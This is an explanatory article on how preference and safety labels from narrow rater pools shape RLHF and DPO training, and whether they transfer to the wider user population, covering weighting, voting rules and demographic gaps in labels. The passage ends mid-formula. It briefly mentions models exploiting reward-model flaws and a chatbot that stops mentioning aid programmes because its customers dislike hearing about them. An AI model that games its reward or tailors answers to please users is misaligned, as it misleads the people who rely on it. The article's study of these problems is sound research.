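# Transferring human preference and safety labels from a narrow rater pool to a wider user population

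## How do ratings from a small group of people come to shape an AI system for everyone?

To decide how their chatbots should answer, AI companies pay or invite people, called raters, to judge sample outputs. A *preference label* is one rater's choice between two responses to the same prompt. A *safety label* is one rater's verdict on whether an item (a conversation, an image, a prompt with its responses) is safe, harmful or offensive. Developers use both kinds of label to train and test their systems.

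A few people, the *rater pool*, give the labels, but the system should reflect the judgements of the *target population*, which may be all the users of a public chatbot. Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they run a trial on one group of patients and want to know what the treatment would do in another. They call a quantity *transportable* when they can compute its value in the target population from data on a different population plus stated assumptions, and they have methods for doing so. Whether those methods would work for labels depends first on what labels do inside an AI system and who supplies them.

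### From label to behaviour

A chatbot's language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. The model becomes fluent, but it also reproduces whatever was harmful or useless in the text. Developers therefore train it further, first on sample answers people wrote and then on preference labels. The usual method for this last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. That version became the template for much later work.

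OpenAI's contractors saw a prompt with between four and nine responses and ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of four gives six pairs, a ranking of nine gives thirty-six. From the pairs on about 33,000 prompts a second model, the *reward model*, learned to give any response y a single number, r(y). A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, connects the numbers to the choices:

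P(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid(r(y) − r(y′)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score leaves the predictions unchanged.

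The formula calculates the score from the prompt and the response, with no variable for the rater, so it treats all the labels as if one person had given them. Suppose that 70% of the raters who compare responses A and B choose A. The best-fitting lead for A is then ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, regardless of who those raters are. If the company had hired a pool in which 40% chose A, the lead would have been about −0.41, and the reward model would score B higher.

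Next, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. This stage needs no raters. OpenAI ran it on about 31,000 customer prompts, using the reward model's scores instead of labels from contractors. A penalty, whose strength Liu and colleagues write as τ, keeps the model close to its starting point, because training without it tends to produce responses that exploit flaws in the reward model.

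The penalty does not preserve the raters' split. In the mathematical optimum, the odds of A over B equal the starting odds multiplied by e^((r(A) − r(B))/τ). With the 70–30 split above and a τ of 0.1, the multiplier is about 4,800. Real training may stop well short of the optimum, but it moves the odds in the same direction, so the system can come to favor a moderate majority's preference almost every time.

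Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a variant that skips the reward model and trains the language model to make preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. It uses the same kind of preference labels, so it depends just as much on who gave them.

Safety labels can be used more directly. A developer can train a classifier on labelled examples to estimate how likely raters would be to call a new text unsafe, then block any text that scores above a threshold. Developers can also use the labels to train the chatbot itself. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), an audit of the public documentation on six families of models, reports that Meta collected safety comparisons for Llama 2 separately from helpfulness comparisons, and asked raters to mark whether one, both or neither of the responses was safe.

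In testing, raters' labels are used to measure how often a model fails. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors answer yes-or-no questions about each output, such as whether it contained violent content, denigrated a protected class or gave harmful advice. They had first asked contractors whether the output was "potentially harmful", but dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. A failure rate from such a test is the share of outputs that this group of raters objected to when asked these questions.

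### Who the raters are

Most of the labels behind commercial systems seem to come from contractors. Developers hire them through vendors such as Scale AI or freelance platforms such as Upwork, and often train them for the job. Crowdworkers take small tasks one at a time on open marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* separates these generalists from a newer class of "expert" labellers, who work on datasets in their own subject. The employment chain can be long even inside the United States. AWU-CWA, a tech workers' union, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 data workers there and described "complex webs of contractors" between them and the technology companies.

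Academic researchers more often use survey panels, whose members have already filled in profiles that researchers can use to fill quotas. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter*, recruited 1,484 people from the panel company Prolific to match the US population on sex, age and race.

Other raters select themselves. On public comparison sites, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. Nobody samples these visitors from a list. Chatbot companies also collect feedback from their customers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a paper on whose values enter the process, describes this as a large gain in diversity because users in 193 countries could by then send OpenAI feedback. But the customers who send feedback may not resemble those who don't.

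The InstructGPT rater pool is the best-known early case. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and 19 of them answered a voluntary survey, so each respondent accounts for more than five percentage points. Of the respondents, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, none was over 65, and nearly nine in ten had a bachelor's or master's degree. For legal reasons, OpenAI could not hire by demographic group. It selected candidates partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers, with a soft cut-off at 75% agreement on flagging sensitive text and on comparing responses. This also narrowed the pool in a way that demographic tables don't show, by favouring people who already judged much as the researchers did.

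Two years earlier OpenAI had used a different team of raters for a project on summaries, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that this team leaned White and American. Anthropic's 2022 pool, as Chalkidis describes it, was entirely US-based and 68% White, and about 80% were 45 or younger. Anthropic had started with Mechanical Turk workers and kept the most prolific. These pools differ a good deal, and the differences seem to come more from where the raters were recruited than from any idea of who the eventual users would be.

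Some recent datasets are much better documented. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces the Community Alignment dataset, gives the fullest account. A labelling vendor supplied 3,603 people living in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, at hourly rates of $28 to $90 depending on country and education. The instructions asked them to follow their own opinion, whereas commercial projects often give raters a rubric. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) used 550 raters, with ten for each scenario, and found that their leanings were much the same across nationality, age and gender. In image generation, the annotators for *HPSv3* (2025), a model that scores pictures by human preference, were 56% women, and 89% were between 18 and 40. The paper presents this as an advantage because such a group captures the tastes of "fashion-conscious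 consumers". That may be so, but it is a choice of target population, and a system trained on those scores will also make pictures for people outside that group, such as 70-year-olds.

### What developers do not disclose

Companies have disclosed less over time about the raters for their large commercial systems. Chalkidis found substantial detail about raters in the papers on InstructGPT, Anthropic's 2022 models and Llama 2, though even the Llama 2 paper omitted the number of annotators and their demographics. OpenAI published nothing further about raters for GPT-4 and its successors. Google wrote that it considers diversity of gender, age and ethnicity for "certain" data projects, but did not state whether those include preference labels. The documents on Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen do not describe how the companies choose raters.

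This may be partly because there is less human labelling to report. Meta wrote that most of Llama 3's training data was model-generated, and several developers now have a model judge responses against written principles. People still contribute, because they wrote the principles and the judging model may have learned from earlier human labels, but their contribution is harder to trace.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure. The average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. One indicator covers how a company pays the people who produce its training data, where those people live and what protections they have. A company could fully satisfy this indicator without disclosing its raters' ages, education, religion or politics.

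Wan and colleagues cite a Microsoft estimate that AI reached 1.2 billion consumer users within three years. Pools of 40 contractors or even 3,603 people are tiny by comparison, though a good random sample of 3,603 users would serve most purposes. The main problem is that outsiders know too little about the 1.2 billion users to tell how any pool differs from them.

Companies in the index scored 25% on average for usage data, and none gave detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. Anthropic did best. It published findings from a million consumer conversations, though these are more about what people do with the system than who they are. The index has indicators for monthly user numbers and usage by region, but none for users' age, sex or schooling.

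Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, has since graded 13 providers in a progress report that AIhub (2026) summarised. It rated the leaders' progress in sharing usage information as significant and everyone else's as moderate. It also noted that providers had published no research on the risks in how they source labour. Anyone outside the companies who wants to compare raters with users has only partial information about both groups.

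### Noise, disagreement and the wrong pool

Complaints about "noisy human feedback" tend to run together three different problems, with different cures.

The simplest kind of error is random, as when a rater misreads a response or clicks the wrong button but would have answered differently on another day. If these mistakes change yes to no as often as no to yes, they cancel out as labels accumulate, and quadrupling the number of independent labels halves the uncertainty.

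Averaging more labels does not always remove rating errors. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many answers are not preferences, because people with no opinion will make up a response on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that raters who work under the same conditions may make similar errors, which would make a large dataset less informative than it looks. For example, if any two raters' labels on an item have a correlation of 0.1, a hundred labels estimate the average about as precisely as nine independent ones.

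Even careful raters can give the same reply opposite labels and stand by them a week later. In the InstructGPT project, the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so those labels can't be used to find where people disagreed. Collecting more labels per item measures this kind of disagreement more precisely but doesn't remove it.

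Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that whether disagreement among raters is a defect depends on what the raters are there to do. A company may want raters only to extend its designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to judge. Disagreement is then statistical noise, and the company should hire people who judge as the designers would, with no need for a representative pool. If the company instead wants to learn what a community finds offensive, the disagreement is what it is trying to estimate, and the pool works like a poll and has to resemble the community. In the third and most demanding case, raters have a real say on the public's behalf, and their claim to it rests on being a random or representative selection.

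Raters can also be careful and consistent but unrepresentative of the users. In an invented example, half of a chatbot's users are under 40, and 30% of them would call a certain reply unsafe, compared with 60% of the older half. The share among all users is 45%, but in a rater pool that is 90% under 40, it is 33%. Increasing the number of labels from that pool from a hundred to ten thousand reduces the standard error from about five points to half a point. The estimate is still twelve points too low, but the smaller standard error could lead the developer to trust it more.

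Only this mismatch between the rater pool and the users is a transfer problem, and collecting more labels from the same pool does not fix it. How often it matters depends on how much groups of people differ in their labels, which has to be measured.

OpenAI checked whether its results held beyond the original contractors. It hired a second set of labellers who had produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first set. Reward models trained on data from four-fifths of the original contractors predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the contractors whose data they were trained on. Both results are good evidence that the reward model had not merely memorised the habits of particular people. But the second set came from the same vendors as the first, and the remaining fifth came from the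 original pool. Ouyang and colleagues called their contractors "clearly not representative" of the people who would use the models or be affected by them, and neither check included a sample of those people.

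## What would have to carry over, and to which population?

Even if OpenAI had asked a random sample of its users to judge the same outputs as its contractors, it would still have had to choose a number on which to compare the two groups. Contractors can match users on one number and differ widely on another. So "the labels transfer" has a definite meaning only once someone specifies a *target quantity* (the exact number to be estimated) and the population to estimate it for.

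### What the labels are meant to estimate

Developers use labels to estimate at least six different things. They can fully correct only some of these estimates through *weighting*, which means counting some raters more than others so that the pool's recorded traits match the target population's.

| Target quantity | Plain average over people? | What weighting the raters can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
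| Share who would call an item unsafe | Yes | Correct it directly |
| Share who prefer response A to B | Yes | Correct it directly |
| Majority verdict | No, it is a share cut at 50% | Correct the share before the cut |
| Mean strength of preference | Yes, but choices don't record strength | Correct it only if someone measures strength |
| Ranking of models | No, prompts and pairings matter too | Correct the mix of voters only |
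| Benefit of the trained system to its users | Yes, over users and their tasks | Little, without results from actual use |

The two shares are averages of zeros and ones. In the invented example of the chatbot with younger and older users, giving the older raters half of the total weight raises the pool's 33% to the users' 45%, assuming the older raters judge as older users would.

A majority verdict records only whether more than half the raters chose a label, so a small error in that share can flip the verdict on an item near 50% but not on one at 90%. The developer also has to weight the individual labels before taking the majority, which is impossible if the dataset contains only the verdicts. Close calls can cluster around one distinction. HateXplain is a set of social media posts that annotators labelled hateful, offensive or neither, and *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza,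 Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) found that 42.6% of all the disagreement in it was between "hateful" and "offensive". A model trained on the majority labels was right on about 80% of the posts where annotators agreed and about 58% of those where they didn't. Some of that drop is probably because the "correct" label for a disputed post was itself decided by a split vote.

Strength of preference is harder to carry over because an ordinary preference label records only which response the rater preferred. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out that nearly everyone will choose a response without a spelling error over the same response with one, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice. The Bradley-Terry formula therefore assigns both pairs the same difference in score. To measure strength, they asked five labellers how much they would hypothetically pay to get the better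 response, on more than 25,000 comparisons. The labellers reported that this took only 6–10% longer. Whitfill and Slocum suggest making the labellers comparable by dividing each person's figures by their standard deviation, but this also erases the difference between someone who cares a great deal about most items and someone who hardly cares. That suits their aim of recovering a single developer's preference, but it would distort a population mean.

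*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and uses the average utility a model delivers for a random user and task as the target. Even with voters who represent the users, the site's ranking can differ from a ranking by average utility, because it also depends on which models are compared with each other, and the site pairs new and highly ranked models more often.

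It is even harder to infer the benefit of the finished system from the labels. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during one DPO run and found that 27% had a worse loss than at the start. Training was improving results on some prompts at the expense of others, with no information about which mattered more. People may also be answering a question that isn't about benefit. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) imagines asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted short stories. In its example, most say yes, but even a perfect estimate of that share would not show whether building the model does more good than harm.

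All of this assumes that raters give their own opinion. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful, and agreed with one another 74% of the time. The second judged whether each post met the criteria in detailed guidelines, and agreed 94% of the time. The third did the same with only a short definition, and agreed 73% of the time. Detailed guidelines therefore suit the case Coyne describes in which raters only extend the designers' judgement.

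### Why a matched pool can leave the answer open

Take two responses, A and B, and a population in which 30% of people favour A by 4 units of reward and 70% favour B by 1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people in the smaller group choose A with probability sigmoid(4), about 0.98. People in the larger group choose it with probability sigmoid(−1), about 0.27. The average probability of choosing A is

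0.3 × 0.982 + 0.7 × 0.269 ≈ 0.48

A single reward model fitted to the pooled choices therefore ranks B first, by about 0.07. But the mean reward favours A:

0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5

The raters in this example match the population exactly, so there is nothing for weighting to correct. An unrepresentative pool could even work better for a developer who wants the response with the higher mean reward, which is A. If 35% of the raters had come from the group that favours A, the average choice probability would have been 0.52 and the reward model would have ranked A first. Weighting that pool to match the population would have reversed the ranking.

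The two answers differ because the sigmoid flattens out. A preference of 1 unit moves a person's choice probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while a preference of 4 units moves it to 0.98, so someone who cares four times as much shifts the probability only about twice as far. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) analyses a general version of this example and shows that B stays ahead however strongly the 30% feel. Even if their preference were infinitely strong, A's share would rise only to 0.49.

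With τ at 0.1, as in the earlier calculation, reinforcement learning on the pooled scores would roughly double the odds of B, while training on the mean rewards would multiply the odds of A by about 148.

B is the right answer if the target is the share of choices, and A is right if the target is mean reward. The mean accounts for how much people have at stake, but it requires units of reward that are comparable between people, and it gives the most influence to whoever feels most strongly. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) would often prefer the mean, but they warn in *Distributional Preference Learning* that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

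### What a pooled reward model ranks by

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the criterion the rater had in mind. They proved that a reward model fitted to pooled data with hidden context ranks responses by their *Borda count*, a quantity from voting theory. A response's Borda count here is the average probability that it beats another response from the set.

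At the best fit, the number of wins the model predicts for each response equals the number it actually had. Predicted wins rise with the score, so if all pairs are equally common, the response with more wins must have the higher score. How strongly raters feel about a response affects its score only by changing how often it wins.

With two responses, the Borda count reduces to the choice share. With three or more, it also depends on how often each response is compared with each of the others. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally common types of people, whose rewards for three responses are 6, 1 and 4 for one type and 3, 9 and 4 for the other. The second response has the highest mean reward, at 5. Raising the third response's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% moves the top Borda rank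 from the second response to the first, even though the raters' preferences stay the same. A transfer can therefore fail because the new population sees different responses, even if its members are just like the raters.

Borda count is also only one of many voting rules. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 23 voters rank three options, and Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs each produce a different winner.

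In general, a better algorithm can't recover the mean reward from the same data. The 30/70 population chooses A 48% of the time, and so does a population in which everyone favours B by 0.07. If each anonymous rater gives one label, the two populations produce identical data, yet the mean reward is higher for A in the first and for B in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a general version of this impossibility, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to any continuous model of how rewards lead to choices.

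Borda count and mean reward give the same ranking if people's departures from the mean reward are independent across responses and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for each one. The rankings can differ when one response matters much more to some people than the alternatives do, which seems likely for safety. Gölz and colleagues calculated the worst-case loss. Suppose someone who gets the maximum possible utility from one response and none from the other picks the first 99.3% of the time. With one comparison per user and many possible responses, no method can then guarantee more than about 40% of the best achievable average utility, however many users take part. Typical losses may be much smaller.

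### Attempts to recover the mean

Aouad and colleagues propose the Sign Estimator as a remedy. The standard method fits the reward model to match choice probabilities, which lets nearly indifferent people dominate the fit. The Sign Estimator instead counts an error only when the model fails to score the chosen response higher. It recovers the ranking by mean reward if people's departures from the mean are symmetric, meaning that departures of any given size are equally common in both directions.

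Aouad and colleagues tested the Sign Estimator by having GPT-4o-mini play 200 personas based on real survey respondents and give each persona's probability of preferring one answer to another. Judged by the personas' mean reward, the standard reward model ranked the wrong answer first in about 12% of pairs, and the Sign Estimator did so in 8%. The result is more encouraging because the personas did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, but their preferences are a language model's estimates of what people prefer. The 2026 conference version of *The Sign Estimator* adds real human-feedback datasets, on which the method predicts preferences more accurately than the standard one. Those datasets can't confirm that the method finds the mean reward, because ordinary choices don't reveal that mean.

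The Sign Estimator also gets the 30/70 example wrong. The departures there are +3.5 for 30% of people and −1.5 for the rest, which is far from symmetric. A wins 48% of the choices, so the estimator picks B.

Another approach is to record how long each rater takes as well as what they choose, on the theory that people decide faster when they feel more strongly. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove that choices and response times together identify the average preference, even if every anonymous rater labels only one pair. The main version of the proof assumes that all raters need the same amount of evidence before deciding. The real data in their tests came from choices between payments at different dates, which take much less reading than choices between two chatbot answers. Standard preference datasets do not yet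 include response times.

DPO has the same problem as a separate reward model. Its derivation treats the average choice probability as if it were the choice probability of a person with average rewards. In the 30/70 example, such a person would choose A with probability sigmoid(0.5), or 0.62, but the true average is 0.48. Shirali and colleagues add a correction that depends on how much rewards vary between people, which brings the prediction in this example to 0.47. Estimating that variation requires at least two labels from the same rater, so the dataset has to show which labels share a rater.

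Shirali and colleagues prove that even when every type of person has labelled every item, a direct method like DPO can reliably reach the best policy only by discarding the items on which the types disagree. To use those items, a developer has to train separate reward models and average them.

### Choosing the population

Once the quantity is settled, the developer still has to decide whose average to estimate. Current users are the obvious candidates because they live with the answers, they know the product, and the company can reach them. But a system partly determines who uses it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, the US aid programme for low-income students. The company trains on its customers' feedback, and the chatbot stops mentioning the grants. The rater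 pool is a good match if the target population is current customers, but it is badly skewed if the target is everyone applying to college.

A company might instead weight users by how much they use the system. Suppose that 10% of users send 60% of the messages, and that 20% of these heavy users would call a certain kind of reply unsafe, compared with 50% of the others. The share who would call it unsafe is 47% if each user counts equally and 32% if users are weighted by the number of messages they send. The second figure better reflects who will be in the next conversation, which makes it useful for predicting complaints. But weighting by messages also gives a person who writes fifty messages a day fifty times the say of someone who writes one, and it's hard to see why frequent use should give someone more say about what is harmful.

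The case for choosing the public is that outputs reach people who never open the chatbot. Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone the system will affect, including small children, whom others would have to represent. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) considers whether only the user should count and concludes that there must at least be limits on what users can get a system to do to others. Another practical advantage is that census figures describe the public far better than any published data describe chatbot users. But many people have never used a chatbot and may judge its conversations differently once they have.

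For some items, the people whose labels have the best claim to count are those the output could harm. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) notes that members of a group targeted by a possibly offensive statement often disagree with the majority of annotators, who may have less experience of such statements. Röttger and colleagues mention a project that had women journalists label harassment aimed at women journalists.

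A serious objection to weighting is that it can reduce the influence of the people at risk. Suppose a slur targets a group that makes up 2% of the public, and 80% of the group would call it unsafe, compared with 30% of everyone else. If the group makes up 20% of the rater pool, the overall share who call it unsafe is 40%. Weighting the pool to match the public cuts the group's influence to a tenth of what it was and lowers the overall share to 31%, so a filter that blocks anything above 35% now lets the slur through.

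The public's share is indeed 31%, but measuring the whole public was a choice. If the developer wants the judgement of the people the slur is about, the target quantity is 80%, and no weighting to the whole public will produce it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, draw the same distinction between the average label in a population and the average within a subgroup. Shirali and colleagues remark that unequal weights need strong justification, and who bears the harm could plausibly provide it. But anyone who weights to census figures by default has also chosen a target, the public, and should be able to defend that choice for the items in question.

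Other rules address the objection differently. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, aim for the system whose worst-served group loses least, which protects a group however small it is. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a system whose outputs reflect each group's share of the population. That may suit questions of style or opinion, but it makes little sense for the slur, because the system would produce it 69% of the time and 31% of people would not want that.

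The choice also affects whom the developer has to recruit. A random sample of 1,000 members of the public would contain about 20 people from the targeted group, enough to estimate the group's 80% figure only to within about 18 percentage points either way. A developer who wants a more precise estimate has to recruit raters specifically from the group, which would then make up a larger share of the pool than of the public.

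## Do raters from different groups give different labels?

Adding more women or more people over 60 to a rater pool changes an estimate only if those people label differently from the raters already there. Most labelling projects can't show whether such differences exist. They usually collect three to five labels per item, and Pei and Jurgens cite a review in which only 12 of 63 datasets of offensive language gave detailed information about the raters. Several teams have since built datasets that record each rater's background, some with dozens of raters per item. A few of these teams report large gaps between groups, and others report almost none.

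### Chatbot conversations

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains safety ratings for 1,340 conversations from an earlier project, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. A pool of 173 raters in the United States and India gave 60 to 70 ratings to each of 990 conversations. A separate pool of 123 Americans each rated all of the other 350, so differences between groups in that set can't be due to one group seeing worse conversations. These 123 raters answered 16 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. A single "yes" made the overall rating unsafe. After the team removed 19 careless raters, 104 remained, including 23 Black and 25 White raters. The 104 raters called about 60% of the replies safe and 33% unsafe.

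Google's in-house safety experts labelled the same 350 conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In most of these cases (30% of all conversations), the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe. These experts also write the guidelines that raters follow, so a company that relied on them alone would get a stricter standard than this crowd's.

Some of the disagreement in DICES comes from how raters applied the instructions, not from their values. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) modelled how individual raters made their decisions and found that some had judged the whole conversation instead of the last reply. Others marked a reply unsafe because they thought the chatbot should have refused instead of changing the subject. If one group misreads the instructions more often than another, the groups will seem to disagree about what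 is safe.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed both sets together, with 252 raters and about 101,000 ratings. One severe rater in a group of ten can shift the group's average, so they used a multilevel model, which gives every rater and every conversation a separate baseline:

tendency to rate unsafe = rater's baseline + conversation's baseline + effects of race, gender, age and education + effects of race combined with each of the others

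The model is Bayesian, so it gives a probability that each effect exists and a probability that it is large. Race alone made little clear difference. Gender alone had an 89% chance of making some difference but only a 38% chance of making a large one. Combinations of race and gender were more informative. White and South Asian women flagged more conversations than men of the same race, while East Asian women flagged fewer than East Asian men. The model estimated that East Asian women were 54% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe. An average over all women would hide both patterns. Still, the model with combinations predicted ratings about as well as the model without them.

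Homan and colleagues call age a strong predictor, but their paper gives conflicting directions for the effect. In the discussion and one figure, younger raters flag more, while a passage in the results says each step up in age is associated with 35% fewer "safe" ratings. The age result is therefore hard to use until someone reruns the analysis on the public data.

The findings on how severity affects Indigenous raters' labels come from only ten Indigenous raters. Their estimated chance of flagging a conversation rose from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for extreme ones, a rise of 33 points, compared with 11 for White raters. Homan and colleagues also estimate that Indigenous raters without a college education were 3.12 times as likely as White raters to report unsafe content, but the 95% interval is wide (0.79 to 15.71) and includes no difference between the groups.

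They also noticed that raters of colour reacted more strongly than White raters to the 350 conversations, which contained more unsafe material. However, a different, all-American pool rated those conversations, so both the raters and the content had changed. When the team used the experts' severity ratings instead, the extra sensitivity was clear only for the Indigenous raters.

### Generated images

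In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues studied images that AI systems had generated from written prompts. They recruited 630 raters, spread evenly across 30 combinations of two genders, three age groups and five ethnicities. Each of roughly 1,000 prompt-image pairs received about 32 ratings, from 0 (completely safe) to 4 (completely unsafe).

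When asked how harmful they personally found an image, women averaged 1.08 and men 0.85. Black raters averaged 1.20 and White raters 0.77, with South Asian, East Asian and Latino raters in between. These gaps are modest. A random rating from a Black rater is higher than one from a White rater about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure is 55% for women compared with men, and 50.3% for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. The age difference is too small to matter in practice, although the paper lists young raters' greater readiness to flag images among its key findings.

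Two groups can give the same average rating and still object to different images. Rastogi and colleagues therefore also divided how well the members of each group agreed with one another by how well they agreed with outsiders. A ratio of 1 means that members agreed with one another only as much as they agreed with outsiders. Of the ten broad groups, only Black raters had a ratio significantly above 1 (1.12) after correction for multiple tests. The ratio was higher among Black Generation Z raters (1.38) and Black millennials (1.29).

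The crowd and the experts disagreed again, this time in the opposite direction. For about a quarter of the images, the majority of experts chose "safe" but the crowd's most common rating was "unsafe". Disagreement was greatest for images showing stereotypes. The choice of images may explain part of this. The team prioritized images that split the experts, starting with those that two of the five had called unsafe. Because these images were labelled safe by only three votes to two, a larger group could easily reach the opposite verdict. The 350 DICES conversations, by contrast, were an even mix of conversations already labelled safe and unsafe.

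### Offensive comments and hate speech

Pei and Jurgens had 262 of their 1,484 raters score 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness on a scale of 1 to 5. Scores differed by 0.02 points between women and men, and by a similar amount between college graduates and people with a high school education. Neither difference was statistically significant. Black raters scored the same comments 0.29 points higher than White raters did, and raters aged 60 to 64 scored them 0.31 points higher than those aged 18 to 25.

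The pattern was different when a separate group of 506 raters judged the politeness of emails. Raters with a degree found the emails about 0.14 points less polite than raters without one did, and every age group over 25 found them more polite than the youngest group did. So education was among the stronger predictors of politeness ratings, though it had made no clear difference to offensiveness ratings. Both tasks used the same recruitment method and the same kind of scale.

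The published standard errors understate the uncertainty in both the positive and the null results. The model had a baseline for each comment but, unlike the one Homan and colleagues used, none for each rater, so it treated one person's 50 labels as if they came from 50 people. If two labels from the same rater have a correlation of 0.2 after allowing for the comments, the true standard errors are about 3.3 times the published ones. The age gap of 0.31 would then no longer be statistically significant, and the gender result would be compatible with a gap of up to about 0.15 points.

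Older work on gender also found a small effect. In *Like trainer, like bot?* (2017), women rated comments 0.043 points less toxic than men did, the reverse of the result for images. Women also agreed with one another slightly less than men did (0.468 against 0.494, where 1 is perfect agreement). In *P1SCO* (2026), a dataset in which raters marked the social dimensions of online posts, men's and women's labels differed more for Reddit and YouTube posts than for Instagram posts, so a gender gap measured on one platform may not hold on another.

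*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) is the main source on differences between countries. Santy and colleagues had 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries relabel 300 everyday situations for social acceptability and 300 statements for hate speech, then correlated each group's average labels with the original ones. For hate speech, the correlation was 0.70 for people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries and 0.39 for those from Latin America. It was 0.69 for White volunteers, 0.56 for Black volunteers, 0.65 for men and 0.63 for women. They conclude that the datasets fit White, educated, young people from English-speaking countries best.

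One problem with these comparisons is that the groups supplied very different numbers of labels. People from English-speaking countries gave 4,025 hate speech labels, about 13 per statement, while Latin Americans gave 65, or roughly one for every five statements. An average of 13 labels is less noisy than a single label, and random noise lowers a correlation. Given the English-speaking group's internal agreement of 0.40, the standard formula for the reliability of averages implies that their correlation of 0.70 would have fallen to about 0.47 with one label per statement, which would remove most of the gap with Latin America.

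The gap by language is more robust. The correlation was 0.70 for native English speakers and 0.46 for everyone else. If both groups had the same number of labels per statement, the correlation for native speakers would still be about 0.62.

The same problem affects Pei and Jurgens's inference that the original annotators of the Reddit comments were probably White. They base it on the correlation between their raters' average scores and the original scores, which was 0.66 for White raters and about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters. But about three quarters of their own raters were White, so the White averages contained less noise.

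Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, found that raters' demographics had very weak effects on whether language models agreed with them. Three models labelled texts from four datasets, including those of Pei and Jurgens and of Santy and colleagues. On a scale where 0.5 means equal agreement with two groups, the results ranged from 0.46 to 0.55. The favoured group also changed between datasets. The models agreed more with White raters about offensiveness and politeness, and more with non-White raters about the toxicity of the statements from Santy and colleagues. How much a text's human raters disagreed with each other predicted the models' agreement far better than any demographic trait did.

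This is reassuring for anyone who wants to use those models as annotators. It is weaker evidence that groups of people label alike, because a model can agree equally often with two groups that disagree with each other. For example, if one group is stricter than the model and the other is more lenient, both can match it on the same share of texts.

### Preferences between chatbots

The largest study of preferences by demographic group is HUMAINE, which Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) report in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific and compared 28 language models. The sample covered 22 strata, which were age, ethnic and political groups within each country, and one person could belong to several.

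Each participant chose a topic and wrote at least three messages, each sent to two unnamed models at once. The participant then picked a winner or declared a tie overall and on task performance, communication style, fluidity of the interaction, and trust and safety.

To turn these choices into rankings, Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley-Terry formula to allow for ties and for the rater's groups. Model A's advantage over model B, written η, is

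η = (skill of A − skill of B) + (1/√3) × (group adjustment for A − group adjustment for B)

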